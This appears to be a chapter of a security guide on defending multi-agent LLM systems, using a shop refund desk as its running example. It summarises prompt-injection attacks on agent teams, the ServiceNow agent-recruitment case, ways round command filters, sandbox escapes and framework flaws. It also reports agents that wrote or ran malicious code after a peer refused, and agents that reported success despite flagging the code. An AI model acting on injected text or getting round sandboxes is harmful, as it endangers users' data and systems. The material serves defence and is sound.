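In a team of agents, an attacker's text can reach an agent that never read the original document, and it may look like a report from another agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tests such attacks in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT.

In the main experiment, a user asked a team to open a web page. The page contained a false error report that led the team to download a file and run its code, which would have given the attacker control of the user's computer. The researchers used four models from OpenAI and Google, two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error report, and ran each combination ten times.

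Averaged across models, the attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. CrewAI's figure was 53%. Ordinary injections, which insert commands into a page, succeeded at most 1% of the time. Even when the user directly asked for the harmful action, GPT-4o never carried it out.

The false error worked better because it looked like information about the task. The agent that opened the page passed the error on. In another case of a confused deputy, the manager treated it as an honest report from its own team and looked for a way around the problem, as it would with a real error.

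One agent's refusal didn't always protect the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and a third agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the manager, which ordered it to run the code.

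A fixed order of agents didn't help much either. The attack still succeeded 58% of the time in AutoGen's round-robin design, where agents take turns in a preset order. The agents could see part of each other's history, and one could run code. The refund desk's fixed sequence therefore also needs limits on what passes between steps.

This study used models from 2024, so its percentages are out of date. Better models may spot more false errors, but a manager still can't delegate work without accepting most of what its agents report.

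Injected text can also spread from one agent to another. Triedman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and Tiwari in which the text contained an instruction for each agent to pass it on. With GPT-4o, the injected text led teams of agents to take harmful actions over 80% of the time.

### The ServiceNow agents

In November 2025, The Hacker News reported a similar weakness in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, such as IT support tickets. Now Assist agents can find one another and share work, and the security company AppOmni showed how a ticket could exploit this.

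Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a user who could write tickets but couldn't read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket with hidden instructions in its description. An administrator then asked a simple agent to categorize the ticket. That agent couldn't carry out the instructions, so it called another agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read them.

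ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The second agent could open the confidential ticket because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the task, in this case the administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The underlying model supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each agent was discoverable once published. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behavior, and it updated its documentation. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue at MIT, lists the case as risk research, not an incident.

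AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person supervise any tool that changes records or sends email. It also sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, but the recommended settings work without it. At the refund desk, the equivalent precaution is to leave delegation off so that the triage agent can't send requests to the refunds agent.

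### Training models to resist

Model makers now train their models against automated attackers, and resistance has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attempts to inject instructions through outside content, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol therefore failed on 3.77% of these attempts, but on only about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), so attacks that arrived through tools were harder to resist.

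Anthropic's models have also become better at resisting these attacks. In a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder also reports that none of the attacks in 129 web-browsing scenarios worked on Opus 5.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

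The refund desk accepts as many messages as anyone cares to send. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ = 0.19, or 19%

The chance of at least one successful attack reaches 50% after about 330 attempts, compared with 18 at the earlier rate of 3.77%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. Sending the same text again may achieve little, while an attacker who learns from each reply could succeed sooner. OpenAI's test also uses the kind of automated attacker that it trains its models against, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

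Of all the defences, training probably prevents the fewest of the shop's tasks from being completed. OpenAI's method aims to preserve the model's ability to finish legitimate work, and the developer doesn't have to remove any tools. A shop that can choose a resistant model should do so. But OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and a success rate of one attack in 500 is too high if a successful attack can empty an account.

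### Filters and attackers who adapt

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Many filters score very well on published lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against an attacker who knows about them and keeps changing the attack until it works.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested new attacks on 12 defences against prompt injections and against users who try to get harmful answers. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

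| Type of defence against injections | Attack success in the new tests |
|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after it | Above 95%, from as low as 1% with known attacks |
| Training a model on known attacks (Meta SecAlign) | 96%, from 2% with known attacks |
| Four filters | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |

The automated attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a customer writing to a shop normally couldn't. Over 500 people entered a competition to break the defences with less information. Together, they succeeded in every scenario where the researchers compared them with the automated search, which succeeded in 69%.

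Successful attacks often looked like routine business text, such as a note about a company procedure. A filter that blocks such notes would also block many genuine ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers, but they found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

Newer training methods may not fail as badly as Meta SecAlign did. It was trained on a fixed set of attacks, while OpenAI now trains against an automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues note that, in image recognition, only training against attacks optimized during training has produced meaningful resistance.

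Filters reduce the number of completed tasks when they block honest customers. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of the desk's 1,000 daily messages. Staff would have to read 20 extra messages a day, which is manageable. If the shop made the filter stricter to catch more attacks, it would wrongly flag more messages. Angry customers might be affected most, because they often write in commands.

### Limiting what an agent can do after reading untrusted text

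A developer can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and design the system so that its obedience does little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

Dongol calls removing an agent's tools a *fence* and gives a computer-checked proof that it prevents injected leaks under certain conditions. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the program must remove every tool that an injection could call, and it must never give those tools back. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single tool call. It covers agents with a plan fixed in advance, but not teams of agents.

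Removing the tools a little later isn't enough. If an agent reads a hostile email, looks up private data and only then loses its email tool, the injected instructions can make the agent send email before the tool is removed.

With a fence, the one-agent version of the refund desk would complete none of the 400 refund requests. It starts by calling `read_message`, so it would lose `issue_refund` and `send_email` before it could use them. Dongol points out that a system that blocks every call passes the security test, so developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

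**The Rule of Two.** Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. Within one session, an agent working without supervision may have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrusted input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The one-agent refund desk has all three. Under Meta's rule, a person or another reliable check would have to supervise it. Approving all 400 refunds by hand would be nearly a full-time job. Splitting the work between separate sessions can avoid that, provided the attacker's text doesn't carry over from one session to the next.

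Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or less serious results of an injection, such as a misleading answer, and a supervisor may still approve a bad action without reading it.

**Fixing the plan or isolating the reader.** Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, each of which gives up some flexibility:

| Design | How it limits the agent | What hostile text can still change | What the agent can no longer do well |
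|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which action it picks, if the text is in the request | Handle requests that aren't on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading untrusted text | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email | Change course because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document | Use details that don't fit the answer |
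| Dual LLM | One model calls tools, and another reads the text but has no tools | The values that the second model extracts | Plan around the meaning of the text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the text | Values inside the program | Handle cases the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimization | The program removes the user's words after turning them into a query | The query | Respond to the user's exact wording |

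In the dual-LLM design, the model with tools can use a value without seeing it. For example, it might set an email's recipient to "the address in variable 1", and ordinary code fills in the address when the call runs.

**CaMeL.** This system, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds access rules to the dual-LLM design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A planning model reads the trusted user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
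2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the extracted value with tags that help it track and restrict where the value can go.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs the developer's policies, which are Python functions that can block the call.

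A hostile email can change an extracted value but can't add a step to the program. The policies then limit the damage a false value can do.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too (2026)* adapts this design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole plan, including its branches, before the second model receives any screenshots. The agent therefore fails a task when something happens that the plan has no branch for, such as an unexpected login page.

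CaMeL's planner is useful for an assistant that often gets new kinds of requests. The refund desk's developers already know the steps, so they can write the program themselves and use only CaMeL's separate reader and policies.

### Keeping the customer's text away from the refunds agent

In the fixed sequence described earlier, the refunds agent received the customer's own words, so that it wouldn't issue a refund to somebody who wanted a replacement. That also gave every customer a way to address the agent that can pay out money. A safer version lets only triage read the message, and limits its output to a category and an order number. Here is the part that handles refund requests:

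```python
class Case(BaseModel):
    category: Literal["damaged", "not_arrived", "other"]
    order_id: int

def handle(message_id):
    case = triage.run(message_id)      # reads the customer's text
    if (case.category == "other"
            or not owns(sender(message_id), case.order_id)):
        return staff_queue.add(message_id)
    decision = refunds.run(case)       # gets only the two fields
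    correspondence.run(decision)
```

Triage's only tool is `read_message`, which returns only the message that started the run. A customer might still get it to write "the manager has approved this", but the program would reject that output because it fits neither field. Triage also starts fresh with each message, so an injection can't carry over to the next customer.

The refunds agent now has access to orders and payments but gets no text from the customer, provided that `lookup_order` leaves out gift messages, delivery notes and anything else customers can write. The correspondence agent needs the same protection. If the decision includes a free-text reason, the shop should make sure the reason also comes only from trusted records.

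This design makes the desk less flexible. A request for a replacement falls under "other" and goes to staff. The refunds agent also can't judge whether a complaint sounds plausible, and in simple cases ordinary code could apply the 30-day rule in its place.

Orders with several items are another problem, because the two fields don't show which item broke. If this affects 50 of the 376 requests for up to $200, and each takes a minute, staff would spend 50 minutes a day on them. The shop could save most of that time by using another model that has no tools. It would read the message beside a numbered list of the items in the order and return only a number. The program would check that the number is on the list before passing it to the refunds agent.

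### Someone else's order

An attacker can still claim that the kettle in order 6001 arrived broken when that order belongs to another customer. Triage would correctly return "damaged" and 6001. The message needs no hidden instructions, and both fields have the right form, so a filter or a more resistant model might not detect the attack.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn in their customer-service example that a user might try to return another person's order. They suggest requiring the user to log in, or limiting the agent to that user's data for the whole session. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise advises security teams to verify who an agent is acting for.

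At the refund desk, `owns` makes this check. The function inside `issue_refund` already compares the order's owner with the sender, but by then the refunds agent would have looked up order 6001, and the correspondence agent might mention the other customer's purchase in an email to the attacker. The program should therefore check ownership before the lookup as well as inside `issue_refund`.

The attacker shouldn't be able to learn which order numbers exist, either. If staff reply to these messages, they should use the same wording for an order that doesn't exist and one that belongs to somebody else.

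### When dividing the roles helps

Dividing the desk into three roles doesn't by itself make it safer. In the version with handoffs, each role has the same tools as in the sequence, but the refunds agent receives the whole conversation by default, including the attacker's message. A free-text summary from triage has a similar weakness, because the attacker can influence what triage writes. ServiceNow's agents also had different tools, but the weaker agent could get the stronger one to act for it.

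Dividing work among agents improves security when the agent that reads untrusted text can't take harmful actions, can't call an agent that can, and passes on only values that code can check. Otherwise, an attacker only needs one more step, and the next agent may be more likely to follow the injected instructions because they come from another agent in the system.

A developer can test a design on paper by assuming that the attacker controls everything triage returns. With a free-text report, the attacker could ask the refunds agent for anything its tools and their checks allow. With the two fields and the ownership check, he can choose only a category and one of his own orders. Dongol's proofs concern leaks and don't cover payments, but the comparison with an agent that never obeys hidden instructions works here too. The most the attacker can get is a refund on his own order, within the shop's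 limits, and he could get the same refund from that agent by falsely claiming that a kettle was cracked.

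## Running code safely and securing the framework itself

The checks inside `issue_refund` protect the shop only while the agents have no other way to reach the payment provider. A tool that runs code written by the model could give them one if it runs that code on a machine that holds the payment key, since the code can then contact the provider directly and skip every check. The framework needs protecting too, because its code handles the keys and runs outside any sandbox built for the agents.

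### Why agents run code

Suppose the shop's manager asks which products caused the most refund requests last month. At 400 requests a day, a 30-day month has 12,000 records. A model that read them all would use a lot of tokens and probably miscount. If it instead wrote ten lines of Python, the computer would count the requests exactly.

Anthropic's *code execution tool*, the guide to a feature that runs code for Claude, lists similar uses, including data analysis, charts, complex calculations and file editing. Coding agents also run system commands. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains that developers of these agents rely on existing programs for jobs like searching files because those programs are faster and better tested than new ones would be.

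A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what code written by a model can reach. It has to enforce those limits even when the model writes harmful code, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

### What each kind of sandbox isolates

| | What it isolates | What the code still shares | How code might get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-level restriction | Blocks chosen Python modules and functions | The program's memory, files and keys | Through a module missing from the block list |
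| Container | Files and running programs, and the network if the developer sets it up that way | The host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system | Through a kernel flaw or a host folder left open to the container |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | The physical machine and the software that divides it up | Through a flaw in that software or a shared folder |
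| Hosted sandbox | The code from all of the shop's own machines | The provider's machines and any data the shop uploads | Through a flaw at the provider, or with keys the shop sent along |

A language-level restriction is the weakest protection, because Python offers many routes to the same function and a list of banned functions has to cover them all. Containers start quickly and use little memory. Virtual machines use more but are a better choice for code that may be hostile, since a flaw in the guest's kernel doesn't by itself expose the host. A hosted sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine on another company's computers, so a developer should ask the provider which it is.

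Trail of Bits calls sandboxing the most effective defence available, and also describes two lighter options. WebAssembly runs programs in a restricted format with detailed permissions. Operating-system sandboxes, such as Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux, use the kernel to enforce rules about what a program can open.

### Files, network access and secrets

The kind of sandbox doesn't settle what goes into it. A developer has to decide that separately for files, network access and secrets.

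The code for the manager's report needs one input file and one folder for its results. The developer can make the input read-only and delete the folder afterwards. Sharing the whole project folder would be easier, but it might expose the settings file that holds the shop's keys to the code.

Code that counts refunds doesn't need a network connection. Without one, it can't send customer records to an attacker, download another program or contact the shop's other servers. If it needs a library, the developer can install that in advance. On a cloud machine, the sandbox has to block both the public internet and the cloud provider's internal address, where programs can often get credentials.

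To protect secrets, the developer should start the sandbox without any inherited keys. If the code needs data from an outside service, the shop's program can fetch it and pass in only the result.

The data, keys and network access given to a sandbox can matter more than the strength of its isolation. A virtual machine with the full customer table and an open network connection can leak the table even if its isolation has no flaws, while a container with no connection, keys or personal data holds little worth stealing.

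Developers also need to test the sandbox's isolation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Before relying on a sandbox, developers can run a short program inside it to confirm that attempts to open an outside address, read a file on the host and find a key in its settings all fail.

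### Why blocking forbidden text is weak

Some coding agents check each command against a list of forbidden patterns before passing it to the *shell*, the program that interprets typed commands. But the shell then removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any commands nested inside others, so a command can pass the check and then turn into a forbidden one. A list of dangerous program names also misses the many ordinary programs that can delete or overwrite files when given certain options.

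Adversa AI's *GuardFall* examined 11 popular open-source agents as of May 2026 and found that ten could let a harmful command through. Paganini (2026), in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*, described this as a way past their command filters. That is true of only five of the ten:

| What stood between the agent and the shell | Agents | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on the raw text | 3 | Disguised commands passed |
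| A filter that first split the command into parts | 2 | Some nested commands and harmful options passed |
| A person approving commands, with no filter | 3 | Users or project files could turn on automatic running |
| A container | 2 | A documented setting ran commands on the host instead |

opencode's raw-text filter missed all 16 test cases, and Goose's missed 22 of 23. A full attack also required the model to issue the harmful command and the agent to run it without asking for approval. The live tests used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused direct requests but issued the same commands when they looked like a routine part of a project. Other models might refuse more often.

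The eleventh agent, Continue, splits a command much as the shell does and asks the user when it can't tell what the command will do. In its default mode, none of 21 disguised commands ran without permission. When the researchers set its command-line version to run commands automatically, 18 of 24 ran or would have run. Much of Continue's protection therefore depends on a user being there to answer its permission requests.

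A list of permitted commands can also fail. Trail of Bits got three popular agents to run arbitrary code through commands their makers had pre-approved, because some of those commands have options that start other programs. If a developer can't use a sandbox, Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent a separate tool for each command, with code that checks every value the model supplies. This is the same idea as choosing `lookup_order` over a general database tool.

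A filter may stop a model from accidentally deleting the wrong folder. But Adversa AI argues that filters make teams feel safe enough to turn off human approval, which leaves them less protected against an attacker.

### CrewAI's fallback to a weaker sandbox

CrewAI used to include a Code Interpreter tool, which ran agents' Python code in a Docker container. When Docker wasn't available, the tool instead used SandboxPython, which restricted the code at the language level. SandboxPython's block list omitted `ctypes`, a module that lets Python call C functions, and code could use it to escape the sandbox.

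Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported this and three related flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes all four in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026).

- **CVE-2026-2275:** the tool fell back to SandboxPython, which code could escape.
- **CVE-2026-2287:** CrewAI didn't properly check that Docker was still running, so a system that started with containers could lose them later.
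- **CVE-2026-2286:** search tools didn't properly check web addresses, so an agent could fetch data from internal servers and cloud services.
- **CVE-2026-2285:** a tool for loading JSON files didn't check file paths, so an agent could read any file that the program could read.

An attacker who got hostile text to an agent with the code tool could combine the flaws to run code on the host and collect files and credentials. The first flaw affected only developers who had added the tool or set `allow_code_execution=True`.

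| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 5 | CrewAI received notice of the flaws |
| March 26 | The flaws became public |
| March 30 | CERT/CC published its note, when no complete patch existed |
| May 20 | CrewAI stated that it had removed the tool and fixed all four flaws |

The statement came four and a half months after the notice. CrewAI had removed the tool somewhat earlier, in the release right after version 1.14.0a3, according to its changelog. The CERT/CC note still contains its March warning about missing patches, so readers should go by the May statement further down.

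In its earlier response, CrewAI called the missing module an oversight but pointed out that it had documented the fallback. It argued that Docker was the main environment and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. A careful developer could have read the documentation and monitored Docker.

However, the objection is stronger than the defence. The documentation also encouraged users to expect isolation. CrewAI's *CodeInterpreterTool* page still promises that the container makes running code safe "regardless of its content", below a notice that the tool has been removed. Developers also mostly read documentation when they set up a system, while Docker might stop running months later. CrewAI itself conceded that users might expect Docker isolation throughout and that the silent fallback could leave their code less isolated than they thought.

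CrewAI first planned to extend the block list, add clearer warnings and consider an option to refuse to run without Docker. It later removed the tool instead and now sends developers to outside sandbox services such as E2B, Daytona and Modal. For the other two flaws, it added checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools. The setting `CREWAI_TOOLS_ALLOW_UNSAFE_PATHS=true` bypasses these checks, so a reviewer should search a project for it.

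### Failing closed

For a sandbox, failing closed means that code doesn't run when the isolation is missing. In pseudocode:

```python
def run_code(code, input_file):
    box = sandbox.start(files=[input_file], network="off")
    try:
        if box.can_reach(TEST_ADDRESS):
            raise NotIsolated()
        return box.run(code, timeout=30)
    finally:
        box.stop()
```

If the sandbox service is down, `start` raises an error and the function ends, because it has no other way to run the code. The manager then has to wait for her report until somebody restarts the service. Running the code outside the sandbox would get her the report sooner, but unchecked code could then reach the shop's files and keys while nobody knew the sandbox was down.

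A missing setting can cause the same problem as a missing sandbox. OSV's *PraisonAI call server exposes unauthenticated agent listing, invocation, and deletion* (2026) describes an agent framework whose server skipped its login check if the developer hadn't set a token. Anyone who could reach the server could then read the agents' instructions, run the agents or delete them. A server that failed closed would refuse to start without a token.

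*It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, an analysis by the security company Safety, found that about a third of the published flaws in AI frameworks involve access control or missing logins. By June 2026, more than a third of new security advisories for Python packages affected AI tools. PraisonAI had 76 advisories and the older web framework Django had 16, though such counts also depend on how hard researchers have looked.

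### Saved state as a way in

LangGraph saves a checkpoint by turning the state into bytes, and it turns the bytes back into Python objects when the run resumes. This second step, called *deserialization*, is dangerous if the saved data can specify which function to call while rebuilding an object, because anyone who can change the data can then choose the function.

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes three flaws in how LangGraph stores and loads checkpoints. Porat reported them to LangChain on November 19, 2025.

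| Flaw | Fixed in | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A search of past checkpoints in SQLite could let a user alter the database command | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 | December 10, 2025 |
| The same type of flaw in the Redis version | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 | February 20, 2026 |
| Loading a checkpoint could run code specified in the data | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1; Porat advises `langgraph` 1.0.10 or later | March 5, 2026 |

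Together, the first and third flaws could let a user of an application run code on its server. LangChain fixed the first within three weeks, which prevented the two from being used together, and fixed the third in about 15 weeks.

The combination worked only on self-hosted LangGraph systems that used the SQLite checkpointer and let users control the filter for searching a run's history. The Redis flaw required the same kind of access. LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL and wasn't vulnerable. LangGraph's download figures are therefore a poor guide to how many systems were at risk.

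LangChain's core library had a related flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-68664, nicknamed LangGrinch. Data from a user or model could pass for one of LangChain's own saved objects, and loading it could reveal secrets from the program's settings. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of `langchain-core` fixed it. Porat notes that this route didn't lead to code execution.

If staff at the refund desk can search old runs, the search screen should offer a fixed list of fields, such as the order number and date, and the program should build the query. Only the framework's own account should be able to write to the checkpoint database, and few people should be able to read it, since it contains customers' messages.

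### The malicious Microsoft releases

On November 17, 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework's main Python package, `agent-framework`, to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) gives the upload times as 20:35 UTC for version 1.26.1 and 21:08 for version 1.26.2. Both were gone from PyPI by about 21:30.

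Eight days later, Microsoft confirmed that both versions contained code that steals credentials and that nobody had authorized the uploads (Taylor, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*). The malicious code was in the published packages but not in Microsoft's source repository, which the company had taken offline as a precaution. Versions 1.26.0 and earlier, the .NET packages and the other Python packages in the framework were unaffected.

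The code ran whenever Python started in an affected environment, even if no program there used the framework. It collected passwords, keys and tokens from settings, files and other running programs, and it tried to obtain new tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The number of victims is unknown. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports about 192,000 downloads a month, or roughly 200 in an average 45 minutes, but many of those would have been for older versions. Read found that the attacker's collection address had captured at most 50 requests. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that, according to the security company JFrog, one of the token requests was malformed and would have failed. But even one successful request could have contained working keys to a company's cloud account.

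Taylor doesn't explain how the attacker got access. SafeDep found that an account created on the day of the attack had permission to publish the package, which makes it the likely uploader. Neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released the records that would confirm this. Removing 1.26.1 didn't stop the attacker from publishing 1.26.2.

An agent framework's package is a valuable target because developers install it in places that hold sensitive keys. The program that runs the agents usually has keys for a model provider, a database and several outside services. Build servers, which test and package software automatically, often also have the keys for publishing it. Malicious code in the package runs before any guardrail or approval gate and doesn't need to manipulate a model. Attackers have also targeted other AI software. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages may have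 exposed GitHub* (2026) describes malicious code in the Python package of the AI company Mistral. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its repositories after hackers planted malware aimed at users of AI coding tools.

### Choosing and updating packages

Microsoft's repository had no release matching the malicious 1.26.1, and each malicious version consisted of one file, while earlier versions had two. Installation tools don't check for these differences. Developers also couldn't have used cryptographic proof of origin to tell the malicious versions from the genuine 1.26.0, because PyPI had no such proof for 1.26.0.

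Microsoft advises developers who didn't install a bad version to *pin* 1.26.0, meaning to request exactly that version, or to pin the individual packages they need. Developers who pin only the main package could still install a malicious release of a related one. SafeDep found that 1.26.0 accepts any release below 2.0 of four related packages. The suspicious account could still publish to all four on November 18, though none had received a malicious release. A *lockfile* prevents such unplanned updates if it records the exact version and fingerprint of every package a project installs, including the ones other packages bring in.

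Waiting a few days before installing a new version would also have helped. SafeDep flagged the first release after 22 minutes and the second after 4 minutes. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected each within three minutes. But waiting also delays security fixes, such as those for LangGraph. The shop could wait by default and update sooner when a release fixes a flaw that affects its own system.

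Uninstalling 1.26.1 or 1.26.2 is not enough. Taylor recommends treating the machine as compromised, replacing every credential it could access, rebuilding it from a clean copy and checking the logs from November 17 onwards.

### What the framework's makers and the developer each control

Only LangChain could repair the code that loads checkpoints, but each application's developers decided whether users could control the search filter. Developers also decided which keys were on the machines that installed the package, although only Microsoft and PyPI could control who published it.

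Responsibility is harder to assign for default settings, as the argument over CrewAI's fallback showed. Developers can change a default, but many never learn that it exists, so it seems fair to hold a framework's makers responsible for what happens when a developer leaves it unchanged. A developer who deliberately turns off a protection, as CrewAI's setting for unsafe paths allows, is mostly responsible for the consequences.

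CrewAI removed its code tool, so developers now have to choose a sandbox, pay for it and configure its network access. But they know which sandbox their code runs in, unless they add a fallback of their own.

### The refund desk's choices

The refund desk doesn't need code execution. For calculations, it only needs to add up earlier refunds, count the days since delivery and compare amounts, and the shop's developers can write a function for each. None of the three agents should have a tool that runs code or system commands.

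The manager's monthly report is a better use for running code. A separate agent in a separate program could write the code and run it in a virtual machine or a hosted sandbox. The input file needs only the product, date, amount and category of each request. Leaving out names, addresses and complaints protects the customers and keeps hostile text away from the agent. The sandbox needs no network connection or keys. The manager can compare the total with the payment provider's figure before relying on the report.

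The shop should use a lockfile for the framework, follow security notices for the packages it lists, and keep live keys off the machines that build and test its software. The risk of a malicious release is another reason to run `issue_refund` as a small separate service that doesn't install the agent framework. If such a release reached the agents' program, a thief could steal the keys for the model provider and the courier, but not the payment key, which would be on another machine. The thief could still send requests to the refund service, which would apply its usual checks and daily cap.

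## Testing whether the roles and permissions hold

The refund desk depends on many pieces of code and settings, such as the ownership check, the $200 limit and the setting that keeps delegation off. A developer can get any of them wrong, and an update to the model or the framework can change how they behave. The shop should test the desk with simulated attacks before launch and again after each such update.

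### What to record

The Agents SDK records a trace of every run by default, with timed entries for agents, model outputs, function calls, guardrails and handoffs. For testing, the trace should let a developer reconstruct each step:

- the claim number, the step number and the agent's name
- everything the model received, and everything it returned
- each tool call's name, arguments, result and status
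- each decision by a check or a person, and what happened afterwards
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the tool definitions.

Developers are most likely to leave the model's input out of a trace, because it is long and often private. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator the traces of 220 failed runs and asked it to find the step that caused each failure. It was right 30% of the time with full traces, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the system's configuration.

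The Agents SDK has a setting, `trace_include_sensitive_data`, that can omit inputs and outputs from the trace. The shop can keep full traces in tests, where the customers are invented. For real customers, it could store the full text where few people can read it and delete it after a few weeks.

A trace can also continue outside the shop. The July version of the Model Context Protocol standardizes the names of the fields that link trace records, so a developer can follow a `track_parcel` call into the courier's server and any service it uses. This helps only if the courier records those fields and shares its records.

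The agent's last message is poor evidence of what happened, because a successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite message. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated airline and shop agents whose success depended on the final state of a database. They had a language model judge from each conversation whether the run had failed. It labelled 99% of the runs as failed, and its confidence separated good runs from bad ones no better than chance. Testers at the refund desk should therefore check the payment provider's test account, the order database and the log of sent emails.

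### Attempts, executed calls and leaks

A test should count three things separately:

1. An **attempted call** is a forbidden call that the model returns.
2. An **executed call** is one that a tool carries out.
3. A **disclosed secret** is protected information that reaches someone who shouldn't have it.

Suppose an attacker asks for a refund on order 6001, which belongs to someone else. If the refunds agent returns a call to `issue_refund` and the ownership check rejects it, the call was attempted but not executed. If `lookup_order` returns the other person's order and the email doesn't mention it, the call was executed but the attacker learned nothing. An agent can also leak a secret without making a forbidden call, for example by quoting its private instructions in a permitted email.

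The three counts require different repairs. Many attempts suggest a weak model or too much untrusted text in its input. Even one executed call means a check is missing or broken. After a leak, the developer has to find out how the information got into the reply.

A tester can detect leaks by planting a *canary*, a unique made-up string, in a protected record and searching every outgoing message for it. The search should include encoded forms of the string, since an attacker may ask the agent to disguise it.

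### Twelve attacks on four frameworks

In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (November 2026), Lazer, Gupta and colleagues report twelve experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. All four used the same model, gpt-4o-mini. The researchers count attempts, effects and leaks separately.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
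| The user tells the agent to read a secret file | One of four wordings got every system except AutoGen's to read it, but none revealed the secret |
| A document contains the same instruction | The same |
| Permitted tools, used in a chain, read and encode a secret | All four read the secret |
| Instructions to delete a folder with system commands | Nothing ran. LangChain's agent tried, and an approval gate stopped it |
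| A restricted agent passes a decoded instruction to a privileged one | All four called the file tool, though LangChain's file had the wrong name |
| Someone redirects a link to a private file after the path check | All four read the private file |
| A file path leads out of the permitted folder | Path checks or a sandbox blocked it in all four |
| A planning agent asks another to open a remote-control connection | The request reached the second agent in all four, and a filter then blocked it |
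| False claims in the current conversation | Agents repeated them in 67% to 93% of answers |
| False records in long-term memory | Agents repeated them in 45% to 49% of answers |
| A forged request from one agent to another | All four failed without a check and held with one |
| A forged approval | All four failed without a check and held with one |

In the first two experiments, false claims of authority and plain commands to ignore earlier instructions both failed. The wording that worked described inspecting the secret file as necessary for a complete summary. This made the request look like part of the agent's task, as did the false error reports that fooled other teams of agents.

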